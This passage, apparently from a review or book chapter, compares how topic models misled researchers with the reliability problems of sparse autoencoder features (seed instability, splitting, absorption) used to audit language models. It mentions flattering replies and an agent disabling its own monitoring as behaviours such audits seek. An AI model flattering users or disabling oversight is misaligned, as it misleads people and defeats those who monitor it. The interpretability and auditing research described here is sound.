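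A feature that never marks a wrong reply can still mislead an auditor if it misses more of one model's replies than another's. Suppose that models A and B each flatter the user in 300 of 1,000 replies, but A does so subtly and B effusively. A "praise" feature catches 40% of A's flattering replies and 80% of B's, so it marks 120 replies from A and 240 from B. This gap reflects a real difference in how the two models flatter, but an auditor who reads the counts as rates of flattery will wrongly report that B flatters more often, by 12 percentage points.

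## How have topic models misled the people who used them?

Many researchers who used topic models did not test them as thoroughly as Grimmer and Stewart had. They relied on quicker checks, such as how well the model fitted the texts, an automatic score for each topic, or a list of each topic's top words. Each can make a bad topic look good, and experiments have shown some of the ways this happens.

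### Better fit, worse topics

A topic model gives every word in a document a probability, so researchers can grade it by fitting it to some of the documents in a collection and checking how probable it makes the words in the rest. The result is called the held-out likelihood. It seems reasonable to expect that a model with a high held-out likelihood has found the real themes of the collection.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this expectation with a task they called word intrusion. People see six words in random order and pick the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is a rare word. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". When the words are "car, teacher, platypus, agile,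 blue, Zaire", they can only guess, and about one in six will be right by luck. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

One topic from New York Times articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Eight people saw these words mixed with an intruder from outside the topic, and seven of them wrongly picked "taxis" as the intruder. A researcher skimming the same list would probably have named the topic "Congress" and overlooked "taxis".

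Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The models included LDA and the correlated topic model, which can learn that certain topics tend to appear in the same documents. The correlated model usually predicted unseen text best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the words that occurred in the unseen articles had an average rank of 852 in its predictions, out of a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 930 for LDA. Yet its topics did worst on word intrusion, where LDA usually did best. Across all the models, those with higher held-out likelihood tended to get lower scores from people.

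Adding topics lets a model capture finer patterns. Chang and colleagues suggest that these finer topics are less useful to people, even as the model's predictions improve. The likely reason is that any pattern that helps predict words improves the fit, whether or not a reader would recognise it as a theme.

In a second task, people judged whether a model had assigned the right topics to a document. They read an article's title and opening sentences, then tried to pick the intruder from four topics, each shown as eight words. The other three were the article's largest topics according to the model. A correct answer scores 0. If the intruder's share of the article is 1% and someone picks a topic with a share of 20% instead, the answer scores log(0.01/0.20), or about −3. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well because it has one obvious subject, while the article "Book"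 scored badly because it covers history, science and commerce. Models that predicted text better did not score higher on this task either.

The test itself may partly explain the correlated model's poor results. Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder can come from a closely related topic, which makes it hard to spot even when the topic being tested is coherent. Eight people per topic is also a small panel. The experiment is convincing evidence that a model's fit can't be used to judge whether its topics are meaningful, but weaker evidence that improving the fit generally makes topics worse.

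### The trouble with automatic coherence scores

Paying people to find intruders is slow, so computer scientists looked for a formula that would predict their answers. The one that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

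To estimate the probabilities, a program slides a window of perhaps ten words across a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. $P(w_i)$ is the share of windows that contain the first word, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both. Suppose two words each appear in 1% of windows. If they occurred independently, they would share 0.01% of windows and their NPMI would be 0. If they share 0.5%, their NPMI is log(50)/log(200), or about 0.74, and if they always appear together it is 1. A topic's coherence score is usually the average NPMI of all pairs of its top words.

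In 2014, Jey Han Lau and two colleagues found that automated coherence scores such as NPMI (normalised pointwise mutual information) correlated with human judgements, and developers of topic models largely stopped using human evaluations. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models without a systematic human evaluation. The evidence that NPMI matches human judgement came from older models, whose topics often look quite different from those of neural models.

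Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, by fitting them to Wikipedia and New York Times articles with 50 topics each. For each model they tried 164 settings and kept the version with the best NPMI, as developers commonly do. At least 15 people then judged each topic in a word intrusion task, and at least 15 rated how related its top words were on a three-point scale. They chose that number after calculating that the panels of eight in Chang and colleagues' study were too small to detect differences between models reliably.

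D-VAE clearly had the best NPMI, an automatic score, and LDA came second. In human evaluations, D-VAE did better on word intrusion and LDA did better on ratings, but all the differences were small. A developer who saw only the automatic scores would have concluded that D-VAE was the best model, which the human evaluations did not confirm.

Hoyle and colleagues measured how often automated coherence scores indicate a difference between topic models that human judgements don't support. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two competing models. When one such score, NPMI, differed significantly between the sets, people's judgements showed no meaningful difference 31 to 48% of the time, depending on the document collection and the task. The best variant of a related score, $C_V$, still gave a false alarm in about a fifth of cases.

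Some of the topics on which people and NPMI disagreed most show what goes wrong:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Mean rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, officials | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

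The abbreviations in the first row often appear together in company earnings reports, so their NPMI is very high, but few readers would recognise a theme in them. "City" and "mayor" are obviously related, but they also appear in many other contexts, which keeps their NPMI low. D-VAE produced many obscure topics like the one in the first row. People said they knew the words in its topics about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores improved a lot, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

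In the second row, the human test failed. "Bedroom" and "taxes" seem unrelated unless you know that the newspaper prints property listings, where the two words regularly appear together. The topic captures a real kind of text, but three quarters of people could not find its intruder. Low intrusion scores are therefore weaker evidence against a topic when the people taking the test do not know the collection.

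In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and asked philosophy students to find intruders among five words. They also measured coherence automatically with $C_V$, which is built on NPMI. Top2Vec, which groups documents by their embeddings, had the best coherence (0.72 to 0.80) but the worst result on word intrusion (69%). BERTopic, which also uses embeddings, had the second-worst coherence (0.52 to 0.62) but the best intrusion result (90%).

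A researcher who chose among the six models by coherence would have picked Top2Vec, whose topics made the least sense to the students. Prouteau and colleagues measured how similar each intruder was to the topic's own words, and Top2Vec's intruders were, if anything, among the easier ones to spot. Correcting for this left the order of the models unchanged, so the difficulty of the intruders does not explain Top2Vec's result. Only five students did the task, so the margins of error are wide and the ranking of the models in the middle means little.

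The automatic scores were of some use. In another task, students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two similar ones. Top2Vec did best, as expected from its nearly perfect diversity score, which is higher when topics share fewer top words. Its topics were easy to tell apart, even though the words within each one often did not seem to belong together.

### Results that depend on arbitrary choices

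Even when readers understand a topic that one researcher found, a colleague who analyses the same documents may not find it, because a topic model's output also depends on decisions that seldom have a right answer.

The most visible choice is the number of topics. With ten topics, everything about health may land in one of them. With 100, hospital funding and drug abuse may separate, and a single trend in "health" becomes several trends that may differ in direction. The number also affects how sensible the topics look. In Prouteau and colleagues' study, people found every BERTopic intruder when the model had 10 topics and 82% when it had 54. For another model, the figure fell from 90% with 10 topics to 75% with 51. For LDA, however, it rose with more topics, and the researchers do not think they have enough annotations to say how the number of topics affects quality in general. They recommend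 choosing the number to suit the research question. A map of a whole discipline may need only 10 to 25 topics, whereas a researcher tracking one philosophical theory may need many more before any topic captures it.

A topic model's results can also depend on where the fitting program starts, which is easy to overlook. The program begins with a provisional set of topics and improves it in small steps until no small step helps. It stops at a local mode, and there can be many of them. Suppose there are four posts of two words each, "hospital grant", "hospital repeal", "farm grant" and "farm repeal". A model that puts each post in one of two topics can group them by subject (hospital or farm) or by message (grant or repeal). In the first grouping, half the words in the hospital topic are "hospital" and a quarter are "grant", so the topic gives "hospital grant" a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.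 Every post has the same probability of 1/8 under either grouping. Both groupings therefore fit equally well, and the starting point determines which one the program finds. A researcher studying farm policy could find a farm topic on one run and none on the next.

A topic model can find different topics in the same texts depending on the topics it starts with. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) supports, as one remedy, calculating the starting topics from how often words occur together instead of drawing them at random. This can make a run repeatable, but the result is still only one of several that the texts would allow. Readers often cannot tell how much the starting topics mattered. Of the 40 papers that Hoyle and colleagues examined, only 11 reported multiple runs or significance tests.

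Before fitting a topic model, users decide whether to drop punctuation, numbers and rare words, and whether to reduce words to their stems. A common stemming program turns both "university" and "universal" into "univers", so posts about student loans and posts about universal health coverage end up sharing a word. Seven such yes-or-no decisions produce 128 possible versions of the same collection.

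Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that preprocessing decisions have "profound effects" on the results of real models. They argue that theory is usually too vague to settle these decisions. A theory of how senators court voters, for instance, has no bearing on whether to stem words. The size of the effect varies between collections, so they provide a procedure and software for estimating how sensitive a particular analysis is to preprocessing. In 12 of the 40 papers they reviewed, Hoyle and colleagues found that researchers had prepared different collections in different ways.

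This freedom can mislead a researcher who hopes for a particular result. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of an analysis in which there is no real effect, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive. If the versions were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Versions based on the same texts tend to give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The researcher may sincerely believe that the version with the expected result is the one in which the model found the right topics.

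Reporting the result for several versions of the topic model is a good defence. Richard Nielsen did this in a 2020 study of female Salafi preachers, showing that the findings held for models of different sizes. This is evidence of reliability, though not of validity.

### Word lists and convenient readings

Most readers of a topic-model study learn what a topic is about from its name and a short list of words. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) gives an example from US senators' Facebook posts. The ten most probable words in one topic were "health", "care", "access", "affordable", "services", "coverage", "healthcare", "medicaid", "mental" and "medicare". Most people would call this topic "healthcare". Ying and colleagues each read 50 posts that represented it, then called it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". Research assistants who saw only lists of probable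 and distinctive words named it "Planned Parenthood", after the organisation that provides contraception and abortions.

The name a researcher gives a topic can change the finding. Suppose women and men in the Senate each write 40 posts per 1,000 about general healthcare, and women write another 20 about reproductive rights while men write none. A topic that collects both kinds of post would cover 60 of the women's posts and 40 of the men's. A researcher who names it "healthcare" would report that women discuss healthcare 50% more than men do. But they discuss general healthcare equally often, and a reader couldn't tell from the ten words that the whole gap comes from reproductive rights.

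Even a well-chosen word list usually contains words that don't fit. Ying and colleagues look at a published topic on the European debt crisis. Its top word stems included "eurozone", "currenc" and "greec", which fit the subject, but also "year" and "last", which could belong to any topic, and "auster" and "deficit", which seem closer to other topics in the same article. A reader who expects the debt crisis will notice the stems that fit and overlook the rest.

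*Words Alone*, an essay on topic models in the humanities, raises the possibility that the models benefit scholars through a "placebo" effect. Topic models give scholars the feeling of exploring huge libraries quickly, which may make them more willing to ask big questions about those libraries. This feeling may help with discovery, but it is a hazard when scholars use the models to measure something.

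### What political scientists showed their readers

Ying and colleagues also checked how researchers justified their topics in print. They collected all 20 articles containing the phrase "topic model" that three leading political science journals published from January 2018 to January 2021. Most of these articles used topics as the thing to be explained or as part of the explanation, so what the topics meant mattered to the argument.

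Nineteen articles showed word lists for at least some topics. Four of them also reported fit statistics, among which Ying and colleagues count automatic coherence scores. Five reported a validation designed for the case, such as a comparison with outside events. One article did both, so 11 of the 19 offered only word lists. Ying and colleagues elsewhere give this figure as 12 of 20. The extra article is probably the one that had a word list in its replication files but did not mention it in the text or appendix.

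Some of the five articles validated only a small part of what they used. One compared two of its 450 topics with external events. Another checked one of its 46 topics this way, though readers could also browse all the topics and sample documents on an accompanying website. Ying and colleagues found extensive validation of this kind in only one of the 20 articles, a study of village assemblies in India that compared its topics with theoretical predictions and with a survey of people who had observed the meetings.

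These counts understate how much work researchers did. Ying and colleagues think careful reading may be the most important validation, but they didn't count authors' statements that they had read the documents, because readers cannot check them. A few of the articles used topics only for exploration or as a secondary check, where less evidence may be enough. Still, most of the articles gave readers little besides each topic's word list and name, so readers largely had to trust the authors.

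### A better intrusion test

Ying and colleagues wanted a test that any researcher could afford, and found that workers often struggled with the original word intrusion task because five or six words give little context. In their version, people see four sets of four words and pick the set that doesn't belong. Three sets come from the 20 most probable words of one topic, and the fourth comes from another topic. In their example, the odd one out is "serve, veterans, overseas, fight", because the other three sets, including "judge, supreme, rights, legal", concern courts and nominations. Someone guessing would be right a quarter of the time. With 12 words from the same topic, people can work out the theme even if one or two of the words are vague.

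Ying and colleagues tried the test on 163,642 of the senators' Facebook posts, using five models. Three were ordinary models with 10, 50 and 100 topics, and a fourth had 500, almost certainly too many for such short texts. They made the fifth, which had 10 topics, deliberately bad by stopping the fitting program after a single step. Its topics still looked reasonable at first glance, because the program had started from topics calculated from word co-occurrence, the method that Roberts and colleagues support. A researcher who inspected only the word lists might well have accepted this model.

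Trained online workers did 500 of these tasks for each model, then repeated them with almost the same scores. They found the intruding set nearly 85% of the time with 100 topics, less often with 500 topics, and least often with the unfinished model. A batch of 500 tasks took a few hours and cost between $25 and $60, so expense is a poor reason to skip the test.

The new test also ranked the models in the same order as held-out likelihood, which was highest for 100 topics and lowest for the unfinished model. Ying and colleagues count this in the test's favour. There is a slight tension here, because Chang and colleagues had introduced word intrusion to show that held-out likelihood was a poor guide to meaning. The two results are compatible if likelihood can identify a model that is badly fitted or has too many topics, but is much less help in choosing among decent models.

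Nobody knows what score is good enough. Technical texts may score lower because their words are harder, and Ying and colleagues advise against a fixed cut-off for publication. The test also doesn't check whether a topic has the right name, so they designed separate tests for that. The words in the healthcare topic clearly belong together, so it could pass easily without readers knowing how many of its posts were about abortion.

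## Do sparse autoencoder features fail in the same ways as topics?

Topic models and sparse autoencoders both describe a text as a combination of themes that nobody chose in advance. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that the resemblance is mathematical. If they are right, the problems found with topic models are a reason to expect problems with autoencoder features. But only experiments on trained autoencoders can show which problems occur and how bad they are.

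### From topics to the autoencoder's loss

LDA treats each word in a document as the result of two random draws: a topic from the document's shares, then a word from that topic. Girrbach and Akata keep the topic draw but replace the word with a small push in some direction. Their continuous topic model produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole text, by adding up $N$ pushes:

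$$D = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n w_n + \varepsilon$$

For each push, the model draws a topic $k$ from the shares $\theta$, a direction $w_n$ close to that topic's typical direction, and a positive strength $\lambda_n$ from a Gamma distribution. The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$.

The derivation requires three assumptions. First, there are extremely many pushes, each extremely small, but their total stays finite. Second, all pushes from one topic point in exactly the same direction. Third, once the shares are known, knowing the total strength of one topic doesn't help predict the total strength of another.

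Because the pushes from topic $k$ all point the same way, their strengths add up to a single number, $S_k$. When the pushes are many and tiny, $S_k$ follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$ and rate $\beta$, where $\kappa$ is the expected number of pushes times the shape parameter of each one's strength. By independence, the total over all topics, $s$, follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$. Girrbach and Akata then write the embedding as

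$$D = W\mathbf{a} + \varepsilon, \qquad a_k = s\,\theta_k$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions. A text with total strength 2 that is 60% praise and 40% food has $\mathbf{a} = (1.2, 0.8)$. Apart from a constant, $W\mathbf{a}$ is the decoder of a sparse autoencoder.

For a given embedding, the most probable strength and shares are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - W\mathbf{a}\|_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

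The squared error comes from the noise, and the other terms come from what the model assumes about strengths and shares before it sees the text. The numbers $\alpha_k$ control how evenly documents tend to spread over topics. Setting $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1 removes both logarithms. Since the shares add up to one, $s$ is just the sum of the entries of $\mathbf{a}$, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - W\mathbf{a}\|_2^2 + \beta\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$$

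This is the autoencoder's reconstruction loss plus an $\ell_1$ penalty, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$ after rescaling. For TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, Girrbach and Akata give a similar argument but replace the assumption of many tiny pushes with a fixed limit on the number of active topics.

A text's actual mix of strengths, $S_k/s$, is close to $\theta_k$ only when $\kappa$ is large, but the derivation gives the plain $\ell_1$ penalty only when $\kappa$ is 1. The loss therefore matches a simplified topic model exactly but only approximates the full one. The derivation also treats a whole document as one embedding, whereas Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder that processes one token at a time.

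Topic models and sparse autoencoders both explain data as a sum of the themes that fit best, but a failure found in one won't necessarily occur in the other. For example, how much the results change from run to run depends on the data and the training procedure, which the derivation doesn't cover.

On one test, the features did better than topics. Girrbach and Akata learned a word list for each feature, merged the features into topics, and had a language model look for an intruder among six words. With 50 topics, it found the intruder 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best of eight neural topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%, and guessing would give 17%. The comparison did not include plain LDA. D-VAE, which had done about as well as LDA in Hoyle and colleagues' human tests, scored only 21%, so some of the neural models may have been poorly tuned.

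### Same data, different features

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, and changed only the seed. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

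Paulo and Belrose then paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with encoder weights and once with decoder directions, and called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

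Some of the features without a counterpart had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted fairly accurately where it would be active. An auditor who uses only one autoencoder is therefore probably missing some meaningful features that another run would have found.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that researchers can achieve high consistency with the right design and settings. They report a score of 0.80 for a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, after choosing the training settings that gave the highest score. The score is the average cosine similarity of matched pairs of features, not the share of features that recur. It would be 0.80 if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, or if four fifths of the pairs matched perfectly and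 the rest had a similarity of zero.

Their breakdown by similarity is more useful. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model rated the labels in a sample of these pairs 8.3 out of 10 for closeness in meaning. In the least similar group, the rating was 1.7. Consistency also depended on how often a feature was active. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most common features but 0.51 for the rarest, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens. Only 127 of about 16,000 features were that rare, but an auditor looking for unusual misbehaviour may need them.

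The largest experiment supports a middle position. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. Features look more stable here than in Paulo and Belrose's results partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used autoencoders with half as many features as the ones trained on Pythia. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

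Autoencoders with an $\ell_1$ penalty had a larger share of stable features, between 76% and 81%, but they reproduced 83 to 86% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK design. Paulo and Belrose also found $\ell_1$ autoencoders more stable, but Song and colleagues ranked TopK higher. Song and colleagues' standard autoencoder had many rarely active features, which lowered its average and may explain the disagreement.

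Gerasimov and colleagues also found that many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation, and that removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction. Together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. Each run seems to produce different directions for that region, just as many different pairs of directions can describe the same plane. Topic models have a similar ambiguity, as in the four short posts that a program could group equally well by subject or by message. If this pattern holds in larger models, instability matters less to an auditor interested in behaviour than the 42% figure suggests.

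Good reconstruction does not show that a sparse autoencoder's features are reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Even those trained on the least data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. But on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of a BatchTopK autoencoder's features closely matched the reference's after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Held-out likelihood was a similarly poor guide to topic quality.

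An auditor who uses only one autoencoder may never notice any of this. The remedy is to do what careful users of topic models did, which is to repeat the analysis with another version and see whether the finding survives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and describe their features as one valid approximate decomposition, not the true one. Recurrence is evidence of reliability but, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, it does not validate what a feature means.

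### How finely to divide the text

Researchers have to choose the number of topics in a topic model and the number of features in an autoencoder. When an autoencoder has more features, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. In an early example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three in a larger autoencoder, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

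Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a definitive list of features. Such a list would have to be complete, and none of its features could break down into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. If a transferred feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed.

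Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an autoencoder half its size. Adding these features to the smaller autoencoder usually improved it. Most of the remaining features overlapped with ones it already had. The smaller autoencoder was therefore incomplete, but much of the larger one's extra capacity went to describing the same things again.

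The larger autoencoders had a different problem, in that a single feature could combine several concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would cover them, but a blue square would then need two active features. With a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, it needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Leask and colleagues looked for such features by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini matched descriptions of the parts to the right feature out of five 73% of the time, so most of the breakdowns were at least recognisable.

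Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size is right for every purpose and advise trying several, which is close to the advice on choosing the number of topics. This is harder to do with autoencoders, because most auditors have to use whichever ones someone has released, whereas anyone can refit a topic model with 20 topics instead of 50. Auditors can still combine features afterwards, as Girrbach and Akata do when they group features with similar word lists into any number of topics without retraining, but grouping can't recover a concept that the autoencoder never learned.

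Splitting can hide a difference between two models. Suppose the share of replies that praise the user is 17 percentage points higher for model B than for model A, and that praise is divided evenly among eight features for different subjects, with no overlap. Each feature then differs by about 2 points. Jiang and colleagues ignored differences below 3 points in their ten-model comparison, so their procedure would discard all eight features. Adding the eight differences together before applying the cutoff would recover the full 17 points.

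### Features with holes

Splitting is fairly harmless if the auditor can find all the parts. It is worse when a broad feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the text it seems to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied it using the first letters of words, which anyone can check.

One of their examples comes from Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Feature 6510 in one of them appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. However, it is inactive on the word "short", and feature 1085, which detects that word, is active instead.

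The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that starting with S adds (1, 0) to an activation and the word "short" adds (0, 1), so the activation on "short" is (1, 1). Two features with a strength of 1 each can rebuild it perfectly, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.20. A single feature that points along (1, 1) can also rebuild it perfectly. Training usually fixes the length of each direction at 1, so this feature needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty is about 0.14. Because "short" always starts with S, the feature for the word can include the letter without adding reconstruction error, and the general feature for starting with S doesn't need to activate on that word.

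Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with a more common one. The common feature was present in 25% of the data and the rarer one in 5%, so the learned version of the common feature missed a fifth of its cases.

They also checked that the missing information had moved to feature 1085, the feature for "short". Gemma can normally name the first letter of "short". Switching off the feature greatly reduced Gemma's preference for the right answer, but this effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction. The feature was therefore supplying the letter.

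To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations with known first letters. They then calculated

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words on which another feature has absorbed the letter}}{\text{words whose letter the probe gets right}}$$

The numerator counts only words for which all the main features for the letter are inactive and a single other feature clearly supplies the letter. The rate is probably an underimate because it excludes cases where several features supply the letter together or the main feature is only weakly active. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that others had released. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer features active at once.

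The absorption rate for behaviours that auditors look for, such as flattery, could be quite different from the rate for first letters. But the conditions for absorption are common. Praise for code is always praise, just as "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on features to fully track bias or deception.

Suppose that models A and B each praise the user in 300 of 1,000 replies. In 30 of A's replies and 150 of B's, the praise is for code, and a feature for code reviews has absorbed it, so the "praise" feature is present in only 270 of A's replies and 150 of B's. An auditor would report that A praises users 12 percentage points more often than B, although the true rates are equal. Reading the replies marked by the "praise" feature would not expose the error, because they all contain praise. Searching the labels might not help either, because the absorbing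 feature's label may mention only code, just as the label "short" does not mention first letters.

Taking a feature's maximum activation over tokens gives some protection against missed words. If a "praise" feature missed a fifth of praising words at random, it would miss a reply with three such words only 0.8% of the time. But the misses are not random, and the feature may miss all the praise in a reply about code. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore caution that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

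Topic models have a related weakness. A narrow topic such as "mental health" takes words from a broader "health" topic and lowers the broader topic's share of the documents.

### Designs that reduce absorption

Training on more data does not fix absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a small fraction of the usual data often had less absorption than the reference trained on 500 million tokens. Because absorption lowers the loss, changing the loss function is a more promising approach.

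Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a design named after Russian nesting dolls. The features have a fixed order, and the first few hundred, say, must reconstruct the activation by themselves. So must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. In the notation used earlier, the main part of the loss is

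$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|\mathbf{x} - (W_{dec}^{(1:m)}\,\mathbf{a}^{(1:m)} + \mathbf{b}_{dec})\big\|_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes and $(1{:}m)$ means that only the first $m$ features take part.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest group contains the feature for S but not the one for the word. If the S feature is active, the group reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the group produces (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. Failing to activate the S feature on "short" now increases the error, because the group doesn't contain the word's feature to make up the difference.

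Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka autoencoders on artificial data, where the general features stayed active alongside the specific ones. They also examined a small model trained on children's stories, where an ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words that was active on "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary autoencoder with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature and the general one was inactive on it. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders had much lower absorption rates than ordinary ones but reconstructed the model's activations slightly less accurately.

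*SynthSAEBench* (2026) supports this choice with artificial data whose true features are known. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered those features best, even though they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly.

Two other approaches look promising. *C2R* (2026) penalizes an autoencoder for using different features for the same thing in different texts, and reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) breaks up patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and this consistently reduced absorption on two models.

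*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not fully remove these problems or guarantee the same features from run to run. The standard measurements also use features for first letters, so a low score is only indirect evidence about a feature for flattery. Jiang and colleagues apparently used an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder to compare ten models, so their comparison would not have benefited from the improved design.

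### Where features differ from topics

These failures are harder to notice when there are more features. Someone with 50 topics can read the whole list and see that two of them belong together, but among 65,536 features it is easy to miss a related feature that has taken over part of a concept.

Topic models learn from the collection they describe, whereas an auditor's autoencoder has usually learned from other data. Jiang and colleagues used one trained on chatbot conversations published in 2023. This helps with comparisons, because adding a third model's replies to a collection can change all the topics but leaves the features the same. However, an autoencoder may have no feature for behaviour that was rare or absent in its training data. Chat conversations from 2023 contain little that resembles an agent disabling its own monitoring, and rare features are also the least likely to recur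 between runs.

LDA ignores word order, so it treats "your proof is correct, not lucky" and "your proof is lucky, not correct" as the same document. A sparse autoencoder feature can in principle respond to one and not the other. However, Girrbach and Akata note that embeddings also carry sentiment, length and style, and a feature may pick these up along with the subject.

For validation, the most useful difference between autoencoder features and topics is that many people can use the same autoencoder. Topic 17 exists only in the study that produced it, so evidence about it is of little use to anyone else. Feature 6510 in a particular Gemma Scope autoencoder is the same for everyone who downloads it, so once Chanin and colleagues had found that it misses "short", nobody else needed to rediscover this. Jiang and colleagues likewise reused existing labels. Sharing also spreads errors, since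 a bad label or an unnoticed gap in what the feature detects affects every study that relies on it. But if auditors published their checks with the feature's number, the autoencoder's version and the kind of text used, later users could build on them, at least until they switched to a different reader model.

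## Does a feature's label say what the feature detects?

A feature's label is a guess about what a few example texts have in common. Reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly can give the label face validity, but it doesn't check weaker activations or texts that fit the label but fail to activate the feature. People can also find convincing patterns in the strongest examples even when a feature has no single meaning.

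### Patterns that change with the texts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem when they tried to interpret BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT represents a sentence with 768 numbers, which they call neurons. When they sorted 164,246 questions from Quora by the value of neuron 221, the top ones asked what particular songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had looked only at Quora would probably have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs".

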